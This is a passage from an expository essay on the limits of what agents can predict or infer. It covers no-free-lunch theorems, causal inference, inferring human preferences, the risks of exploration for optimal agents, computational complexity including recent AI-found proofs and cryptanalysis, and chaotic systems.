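Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language that would rule out such languages. One proposal is to require easy translation to and from some standard language. But the dogmatic language above can run any standard program with about 7 extra bits, and we would still have to choose the standard language. Markus Müller tried weighting languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. These results are strong evidence that a preference for simplicity does not, by itself, determine what an agent should believe about things it has never tried, but weak evidence about how a sensibly designed agent would behave, because a prior as bad as the dogmatic one has to be constructed deliberately.

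### Can one learner be best everywhere?

Suppose four objects each have a label, 0 or 1, and a learner has seen three of the labels. Two of the 16 possible ways to label the objects match what the learner has seen, one with a 0 on the last object and one with a 1. If all 16 are equally likely, every method of guessing the last label is right half the time, including a method that guesses against any pattern in the first three.

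The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this example. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a version for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In their setting, an algorithm examines points one at a time to find, for example, the one with the lowest cost. Averaged over every possible assignment of costs to points, all algorithms that never revisit a point do equally well, so one that always moves towards higher costs finds low costs as often as one that moves towards lower costs.

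The usual reply is that our world is not drawn uniformly at random from all possible worlds. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorems' assumption of uniformity "absurd" for real situations. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support the reply with measurements in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Compression can shorten at most one in 512 random strings by ten bits or more, but real datasets shrink far more. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of several tables of data. The compressed labels, with the network included, took up much less space than random labels would need.

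Neural networks seem to be biased toward simple patterns, which are also common in the world. Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data, such as airline delays, into pictures and trained networks designed for image recognition on them. The networks still learned rules that held for new rows of the tables. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned much higher probability to number sequences generated by simpler formulas, and even language models with random weights favored simpler sequences.

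Wolpert and Macready wrote in 1997 that no real class of problems is an even draw, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the even average as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms. He argues that knowing the world is uneven does not favour any particular algorithm, because the same theorem holds when one averages over all the ways it could be uneven. An agent has to know how the world is uneven. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, which means testing several methods on held-back data and choosing the one that does best. Choosing the one that does worst would be just as good on average over all possible worlds. Every scientist prefers the first procedure, but nobody has written down the assumption that justifies it.

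The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that the datasets people have collected so far are simple. Expecting the next one to be simple too is a further induction, and David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that using induction to justify induction is circular. The theorems give no reason to expect an AI system to fail at any particular task, and assuming simplicity has worked extremely well so far. But they do mean that an agent can't prove, without assumptions, that assuming simplicity will keep working.

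### Seeing and doing

An agent can know exactly how often things occur together and still not know what would happen if it intervened. Suppose X and Y are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. X might be a fair coin flip that Y copies with a 10% chance of error, or Y might be the coin flip and X the copy. Or both might copy a hidden coin, X perfectly and Y with a 10% chance of error. The frequency of each combination of X and Y is the same in all three cases.

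| | Y is 1 when X is seen to be 1 | Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1 | X is 1 when someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden coin causes both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A million more observations would only confirm the first column. Setting X in an experiment distinguishes the first case from the other two, and then setting Y distinguishes those two from each other.

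Mistaking a correlation for the effect of an action can kill people. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take it than among those who don't, but only 25% would survive if every patient took it, against 40% if nobody did. The doctors had been giving the drug mainly to patients it could help. If an agent learned from the hospital's records and then treated everyone, many more patients would die.

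The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into a hierarchy of three levels. Questions at the lowest level are about what to expect after seeing something, those at the middle level are about what would happen after doing something, and those at the highest are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that facts at a lower level almost never settle all the questions at a higher one. The theorem describes a system by its observed variables, some hidden chance factors, and a rule that sets each observed variable from the others and the chance factors. If such a system is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that lower-level facts settle every higher-level question is zero. More data of the same kind or more computation would not change this.

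Even perfect experiments can leave questions unsettled at the highest level, about what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Suppose a trial gives a drug to a random half of the patients, and half of each group survives. In one possible world, the drug does nothing, and half the patients would die with or without it. In another, half the patients survive only if they take it, and the other half only if they don't. Every trial of the drug gives the same result in both worlds, because no trial can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. But when a treated patient dies, the drug made no difference in the first world and caused the death in the second. If a blood test could distinguish the two kinds of patient, the agent could tell the worlds apart by running a separate trial on each kind.

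Bareinboim and colleagues warn that causal inference is still possible under the theorem but requires assumptions. Even modest ones can help a lot, such as a diagram of which variables directly affect which. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information is missing without such assumptions. In the families of systems it studies, the information needed to get from observations to the effects of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, even when a few bits are enough to describe all the observations. Getting from the effects of interventions to what would have happened had things been different takes a similar amount of additional information. If the diagram is known and every combination of values sometimes occurs, observations are enough to determine the effects of interventions. But if there are hidden common causes, some of the information is still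 missing, even for an agent that knows how the observed variables are connected.

### What people want and where they go wrong

People's goals are even harder to settle, because an agent could predict everything a person will ever do without knowing what the person wants. If a woman buys a lottery ticket every week, three different explanations would predict the same purchases. She may want money and misjudge the odds, or she may judge the odds correctly and enjoy a few days of hope. In principle, she could also dislike money but be so bad at pursuing her goals that she keeps paying for chances to get more of it.

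Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.

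Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best action unchanged. Other ambiguity disappears once an agent has watched a rational person in enough different environments. Ambiguity about a person's irrationality remains, and it can lead to large losses. Suppose an agent must choose between two options for someone, one worth 1 to that person and the other −1. A wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one. An agent with no idea which is which can do no better than toss a coin, for an expected loss of 1, because if it favours one option, that option may be the worse one. In general, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

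People usually get around no-free-lunch results by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this fails for inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. Any full account of a person has to reproduce their behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Three absurd accounts come close to this minimum. In the first, the person has no preferences and simply runs a fixed routine. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. The third reverses the second, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. A believable account is longer because it also has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Any believable account also has a counterpart of about the same length that flips the sign of both the rewards and the planner, so the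 person most wants to avoid everything they seem to want.

These arguments are partly informal because they require a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined. Solomonoff's prior has the same problem. Someone could design a language that gives the true account the shortest code, but they would need to know already which account was true.

An agent can infer more about what people value from their choices if it makes stronger assumptions. A common one is that people choose at random but favour better options, with the odds growing exponentially with the difference in value. Under this assumption, someone who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time values tea about one unit more, where the size of a unit depends on how random their choices are. The method fails when people make systematic mistakes. An agent using it would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit values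 smoking highly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. An agent could be given those assumptions. It could also ask people what they want, but their answers are behaviour too, and they are evidence only if the agent already assumes something about how people's words relate to their wishes.

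### The price of finding out

Experiments can settle many other questions, but they involve some loss. Suppose a hospital has two treatments, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%, and does not know which is which. Every patient who gets the worse treatment has a lower chance of recovery, but if the hospital drops a treatment too early, it may drop the better one.

A standard result in statistics, named after Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, says how much of this cost is unavoidable. It applies to any method that learns to choose well whatever the true cure rates are. Over a large number of patients $n$, such a method must give the worse treatment on average to at least about

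$$\frac{\ln n}{D}, \qquad D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204$$

of them. $D$ measures how quickly results from a treatment that cures 50% become distinguishable from those of one that cures 60%. After $k$ patients, the chance that a treatment slightly better than 60% would produce results as poor as those seen so far is very roughly $e^{-Dk}$. To keep the risk of wrongly abandoning it down to about one in $n$, the hospital needs $k$ to be about $\ln n / D$.

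For 10,000 patients this comes to about 450 who get the worse treatment, and so about 45 fewer cures. For a million patients it is about 680. Each tenfold increase adds around 113 patients, so the number never stops growing, although it becomes a tiny share of the total. No amount of intelligence lowers this figure if the results of treatment are the only evidence. (A theory of how the drugs work might lower it, since that would be evidence of another kind.)

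The hospital can recover from its mistakes because the next patient arrives regardless. A trap is a state from which an agent can never get back to the results it could have had. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and a second gives either 1 forever or 0 forever, but an agent that presses the second can never go back to the first. No learning rule does well in both cases, because an agent that never presses the second button loses 0.5 per step if that button gives 1, and an agent that does press it loses 0.5 per step if it gives 0.

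### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Without that assumption, researchers have to settle for a weaker goal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, with probability 1,

$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0,$$

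where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect from then on, and $V^*$ is what the best possible policy could expect from the same position. The comparison starts from where the agent is now, so an agent stuck in a trap passes the test as soon as it does as well as anyone could in that trap. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero.

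For years nobody knew whether an agent could meet the strong version in all computable environments that involve chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter described one, called Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq works as long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. The more it expects to learn from a series of actions, the more likely it is to try them. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less often, but it never stops.

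Meulemans and colleagues note that this sort of exploration is also the usual remedy for a dogmatic prior. A year after Inq, its designers proved that such exploration is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose long-run value approaches the maximum. They show that, under these assumptions, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything repeatedly.

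To see why, suppose the agent often stands at the edge of a cliff, has jumped nine times and will never jump again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth jump and gives the maximum reward forever after. A program can describe this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. But the agent never makes the tenth jump, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it passes up the maximum reward every time it reaches the edge. Since its actual rewards stay below the maximum, the gap between what it gets and what it could get never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies to any number of jumps and to any plan that a program can carry out, in any situation that keeps recurring.

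If each jump has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 jumps, and its chance of surviving unlimited jumps is zero. The only other possibility is that at some point it stops having recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable real-world agent, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer come to harm. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, whose opportunities to destroy themselves may continue but become too rare to make up a steady share of their time.

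The theorem covers any event, so it does not depend on a definition of destruction. "Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the mathematics requires, since an agent would also count as incapacitated if someone had fenced off every cliff. The theorem gives no timescale. It also relies on a very demanding guarantee, which forces the agent to take seriously worlds where the first nine jumps break bones and the tenth leads to paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful.

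The theorem does not apply to AIXI, for much the same reason. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it stops exploring when the expected gain no longer makes up for the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives nothing until some unknown moment, after which it gives 1 forever. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this moment will never come, and a 25% chance that it has come already. Trying the second button at the start is worthwhile, because its expected value is at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and no later attempt is worthwhile.

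That is sensible behaviour, but a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI in its room in the same way. To correct every false belief, an agent must explore so much that it will eventually do whatever can destroy it. If it stops exploring sooner, it may keep a false belief forever. A more intelligent agent still faces this choice, although better evidence about which actions are dangerous can reduce the resulting harm.

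### Borrowing someone else's caution

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching, both about the environment and about how the mentor acts. The mentor need not be especially good at the task but must be someone who can be trusted to avoid disasters.

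Mentee's two guarantees assume that it does not become ever more far-sighted and that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The first is that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero over time. The second is that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. It may do better, because it can combine what the mentor has shown it into its own plans. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to be safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can generalise badly and enter a trap that any mentor would have avoided.

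Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents built to be asymptotically optimal, including Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was small, and the mentor knew every danger, which few human mentors could do for a new technology.

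The paper compares this arrangement to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child's experiments can end in a broken arm but not a broken neck. The drawback of this protection is that Mentee may never discover the best available option if the mentor never tries it, and Mentee's guarantee does not require it to.

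## Which problems stay too expensive to solve exactly?

An agent can have all the information a decision depends on and still not have time to work out the best choice. A host deciding which of 400 people to invite to a party has $2^{400}$, or about $2.6\times10^{120}$, possible guest lists. Seth Lloyd's *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. By that estimate, even a computer made of the entire observable universe could not have checked every list.

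Lloyd's estimate uses a quantum-mechanical limit on how fast a system with a given energy can change from one state to a clearly different one. For a one-kilogram computer with all its mass converted to usable energy, the limit is about $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second. At one operation per list, it would check every possible guest list for 200 people in about 94 years, and each extra person would double the time. A quantum computer can search in roughly the square root of the number of steps, so it could handle 400 people in the time an ordinary search takes for 200. No quantum method that only tests lists can do much better.

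These figures rule out trying every list, but the host may not need to. If the host simply likes some of the people and dislikes the others, they can find the best list by deciding on each of the 400 people separately.

### Two conditions or three

Now suppose the guest list must meet at least one of the two conditions in each of the party's rules, such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob". The host can tentatively invite Bob, which forces an invitation for Ann, which may force other decisions. If these decisions don't contradict each other, the host can keep them all, because they satisfy every rule they affect. If they do, the host tries leaving Bob out instead, and if that also leads to a contradiction, no list works. The host makes at most two attempts per person, or 800 for 400 people.

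If each rule has three conditions, such as "invite Ann, leave out Bob or invite Carol", inviting Bob no longer determines who else must be invited. The host has to choose between Ann and Carol, and either choice can lead to more choices. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

A method is technically efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method, such as the party with two-condition rules. NP is the class where every "yes" has a solution that can be checked efficiently. The three-condition party is in NP because checking a list against the rules is easy, even when finding one is not. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example, which is finding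 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT, the Facebook problem and tens of thousands of other problems are NP-hard. The P versus NP question is whether efficient methods for them exist.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a program can try one solution after another and reuse the same memory. For many games with a limited number of moves, deciding whether a player can win whatever the opponent does is also in PSPACE. Usually nobody can check the answer quickly, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every line of play.

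### Judging, planning and settling for less

Agents that reason with probabilities often face such problems. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows for direct influences and tables of probabilities. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. The party problem shows why, because it can be written as a network in which a fair coin flip decides whether each person comes and a final item is true only if every rule holds. That item has a probability above zero only if some guest list satisfies all the rules. If exactly one of the possible lists for 400 people satisfies them, the probability is about $4\times10^{-121}$.

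Simulating the party 10,000 times would usually estimate this probability to within a percentage point. But agents mostly need the probability of something given what they have observed, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating this even roughly is NP-hard. Suppose a program could always estimate such probabilities with an error of less than 50 percentage points. The host asks how likely Ann is to come, given that all the rules hold. If the estimate is 50% or more, the true probability is above zero, so some acceptable list includes her. If the estimate is lower, some acceptable list leaves her out. The host includes or excludes Ann accordingly, adds that decision to the evidence and asks about Bob. After 400 questions, the host has an acceptable list if one exists.

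Planning becomes harder when the agent can't see everything. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that an algorithm can find the best plan efficiently if the agent always knows the current state of its world and all the states can be listed. If the agent has only partial observations, finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A robot that gets one of ten sensor readings at each step can have $10^{20}$ different histories after 20 steps, and the best plan might treat each one differently.

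Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, when there is no limit on the number of steps, no program can determine in every case whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. These planning problems can encode any computer program, so a method that solved them all would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof matters less to an agent that discounts the future. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the 44th step makes up less than 1% of the greatest possible total, and the agent can ignore it, though planning the first 44 steps may still take too much computation.

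The host could also settle for a list that breaks only a few rules. If the host tosses a coin for each person, a three-condition rule breaks only if all three conditions fail, which happens one time in eight when they concern different people. So 875 out of 1,000 such rules hold on average. An efficient method can guarantee at least that many by deciding about one person at a time, never lowering the average number of rules that would hold if coin tosses settled the rest. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8, such as 88%, even when some list satisfies every rule.

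### What rests on an assumption

Some limits on efficient computation need no assumption. The time hierarchy theorem, from 1965, shows that programs with more time can solve more problems. Its proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument about halting: the contrary program runs each program on its own text for at most $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the text, before giving the opposite answer. It always finishes, in somewhat more than $2^n$ steps, but no program that always finishes within $2^n$ steps can match all its answers. One consequence is that no efficient method can tell who wins from every chess position on larger and larger boards, whether or not P = NP. (The ordinary board has finitely many positions, so the theorem does not apply to it.)

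Nobody has a proof like this for 3-SAT or for inference in Bayesian networks. Their difficulty depends on P ≠ NP, which most experts believe. Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for an efficient method and failed, and, more persuasively to him, a single success would efficiently solve every problem in NP. More specific assumptions about hardness lack the second reason.

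AI settled two of those assumptions in October 2026, proving the Unique Games Conjecture and disproving the strong exponential-time hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either in the near future. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), strengthens the evidence for many limits on approximation. Suppose a museum wants to place as few cameras as possible at junctions so that every corridor has one at an end. Repeatedly choosing a corridor without a camera and putting one at each end uses at most twice the minimum. The proof implies that no efficient method can guarantee to use at most 1.99 times the minimum, unless P = NP.

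The exponential-time hypothesis, which the strong version implies, was that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows like $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is slightly slower than $n$. The method saves no time in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. It also doesn't provide a faster way to find the shortest tour through a list of cities.

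In November, AI proved a limit that resembles P ≠ NP but requires no assumption. Suppose a table shows which of 20 workers can do which of 20 jobs, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. The table's permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job. For a two-by-two table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad+bc$ and the determinant is $ad-bc$. For a 20-by-20 table, both are sums of about $2.4\times10^{18}$ products, but the minus signs in the determinant make it possible to compute it in a few thousand steps.

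On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication. Leslie Valiant conjectured this result, written VP ≠ VNP, in the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations for an $n$-by-$n$ table as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, but it is far below the roughly $2^n$ operations of the best known method. The result does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, such as inspect the individual digits of a number.

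P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis failed, then rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He has also changed his mind about the timing of a proof, writing a day later in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that one felt "not far" away. The same post gives a reason to be wary of expert confidence about hardness. Many of his colleagues had been sure that programs could multiply $n$-by-$n$ matrices in close to $n^2$ steps, but OpenAI proved that the right exponent is 9/4.

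### Unpredictability on purpose

Cryptographers deliberately make things hard to predict. Anyone with the key can read a message immediately, while everyone else should face a search too long to finish.

One kind of encryption is secure even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computation. Two people share a secret key, a string of random letters as long as the message, and use each letter to shift the corresponding letter of the message. An eavesdropper who intercepts six letters can't tell whether they stand for "attack" or "defend", because each word has a key that would produce those letters, and all keys are equally likely. But the two people can use each key only once, so most systems use short keys and rely on hard computational problems instead.

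If P = NP and the algorithms for solving NP problems were fast in practice, encryption systems with short keys would fail, because it is easy to check whether a guessed key works. P ≠ NP would not be enough to make them safe, because it would only mean that every efficient method fails on some inputs, and a code has to resist attack for almost every key. Nobody has proved that any short-key system does. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, says that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

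AI has begun to test that trust. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in it after about 60 hours. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the discovery cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration as a US standard. In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

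In another AI discovery, Anthropic found a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of those newer standards, but this mathematical advance is far from a usable attack. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports a review panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, even at the lowest security level. Lloyd's figure for the whole universe is about $2^{399}$. The panel still advised organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that a single discovery can't break everything.

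An agent without the key can't predict an encrypted message unless someone finds a shortcut for breaking the encryption, and more capable agents are more likely to find one. The exception is a message encrypted with a random key as long as the message itself, which no shortcut can break.

### Hard problems that people solve anyway

An NP-hard problem can be easy most of the time. If P ≠ NP, every efficient method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or never come up. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on problems with millions of variables, such as checking a chip's design. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and adds a rule against that combination, which often rules out a vast number of other possibilities. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version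 of the method that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis will ever beat these solvers. He also struggles to name a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still needs P = NP.

Problems that agents face often have structure that makes them easier. If no two quantities in a Bayesian network are connected by more than one path, an efficient method calculates the probabilities exactly. Approximation can help too. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2004 that an efficient method using random choices can estimate the permanent of any table without negative numbers to within 1%, or any other fixed percentage. The manager with 20 workers and 20 jobs can learn roughly how many ways there are to assign them. Choosing the most valuable load that a van can carry is also NP-hard, but an efficient method can find a load whose value is within 1% of the best possible.

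How useful an approximation is depends on the task. A load worth 99% of the best one is nearly as good, but a key with 99% of its digits right usually decrypts nothing. The source of the problem also matters, because an opponent can look for inputs on which an agent's method fails. Some of the questions people most want to answer about AI are hard in the same way. For example, determining whether a neural network can ever produce a given output is NP-hard.

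### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from computational hardness in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to prove that creating AI with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any computer that could be built, and that any systems made in the near future will be "decoys" at best.

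Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She wants a learning method that turns these examples into a program of limited size, which only has to behave appropriately slightly more often than chance. They show that an efficient method for doing this would also efficiently solve an NP-hard problem. So if a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP is true, no such method exists.

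Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses. But an engineer needs a method only for the human pattern, and the proof doesn't show that this pattern is hard to learn. To repair the argument, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove that the human pattern is hard, and account for the built-in biases of particular learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

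Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The proof uses no facts about people, so if it showed that nobody can learn to imitate them, it would show the same about thermostats. But a child could learn from a few examples that a thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees, which is also a pattern of responses to situations. Language models, which learn from human writing, already predict people's next words far better than chance. Calling these models decoys doesn't help the proof, because success in the proof is defined by behaviour.

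The theorem shows that some behaviour with a short description is too hard to learn from examples. If someone answered every yes-or-no question by running it through a strong cipher with a secret key, the engineer probably couldn't imitate them, however many answers the engineer collected, though most people are easier to predict.

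## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

The path of a pinball is easy to compute from an exact starting point, since the ball rolls in straight lines and leaves each obstacle at the angle it arrived. A real pinball is hard to predict because nobody can measure exactly where it starts, and each bounce magnifies the error. This magnification of small errors is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and a system that has it is chaotic. The weather is the best-studied example. A more capable agent can measure the starting state more precisely, but each improvement extends its forecasts only a little, and in turbulent air further improvements may eventually stop helping.

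### The horizon formula

Let $\delta_0$ be the error in the measured starting state. In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially on average:

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. If $\Delta$ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, setting $\delta(t)=\Delta$ and solving for the time gives

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

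When $\Delta$ is as large as the system's ordinary variations, $T$ is roughly the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than the long-run average.

Suppose errors double every day, so that $\lambda$ is about 0.69 per day. If the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast is good for about ten days. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds about ten days each time.

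In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) caution that the formula strictly holds only while the errors are very small. For a system with a single characteristic scale, "very small" means much smaller than the range over which the system varies. The formula can be very misleading for turbulent air, which has eddies of many sizes.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses pinball to show that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. He considers a table with no slope or friction, where the ball bounces between three disks. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two is 5 cm.

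Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. The difference in angle is at least $d/R$, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d=5d$$

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, which makes the Lyapunov exponent at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

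| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width | 16.2 |

Each row is 1,000 times more precise than the one before and adds about four bounces. Heninger says that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but that nobody could predict it beyond 12.

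He bases the limit of 12 bounces on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But for an object this heavy, the principle allows far more precision than an atom's width. An 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second could in principle start with an uncertainty of about $10^{-17}$ metres, which would allow around 22 bounces. His conclusion still largely holds, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces. Real launchers and disks also have irregularities much larger than an atom.

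### When smaller errors stop helping

In turbulent air or water, small errors grow much faster than large ones. The fluid moves in swirls called eddies, which contain smaller eddies. An eddy's turnover time is roughly how long it takes to go round once. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another has a turnover time about 63% as long.

An error that affects only the smallest eddies will disturb eddies twice as wide within about one turnover time, and then spread to the next size up. If the largest eddies take an hour to turn over, the total time before the error reaches and spoils them is about

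$$1+0.63+0.40+0.25+\dots\approx2.7\text{ hours}.$$

A forecaster who measures eddies down to an eighth of the largest size can predict the flow about 137 minutes ahead. Measuring down to a thousandth raises this to 161 minutes, but no finer measurement can extend it past 162.

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids can be predicted only up to a time limit that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (from an abstract quoted by Valadão and colleagues). Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit, although in popular use it covers any sensitive dependence. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) notes that researchers have since observed Lorenz's mechanism in simulations of both the full equations of fluid motion and simplified models.

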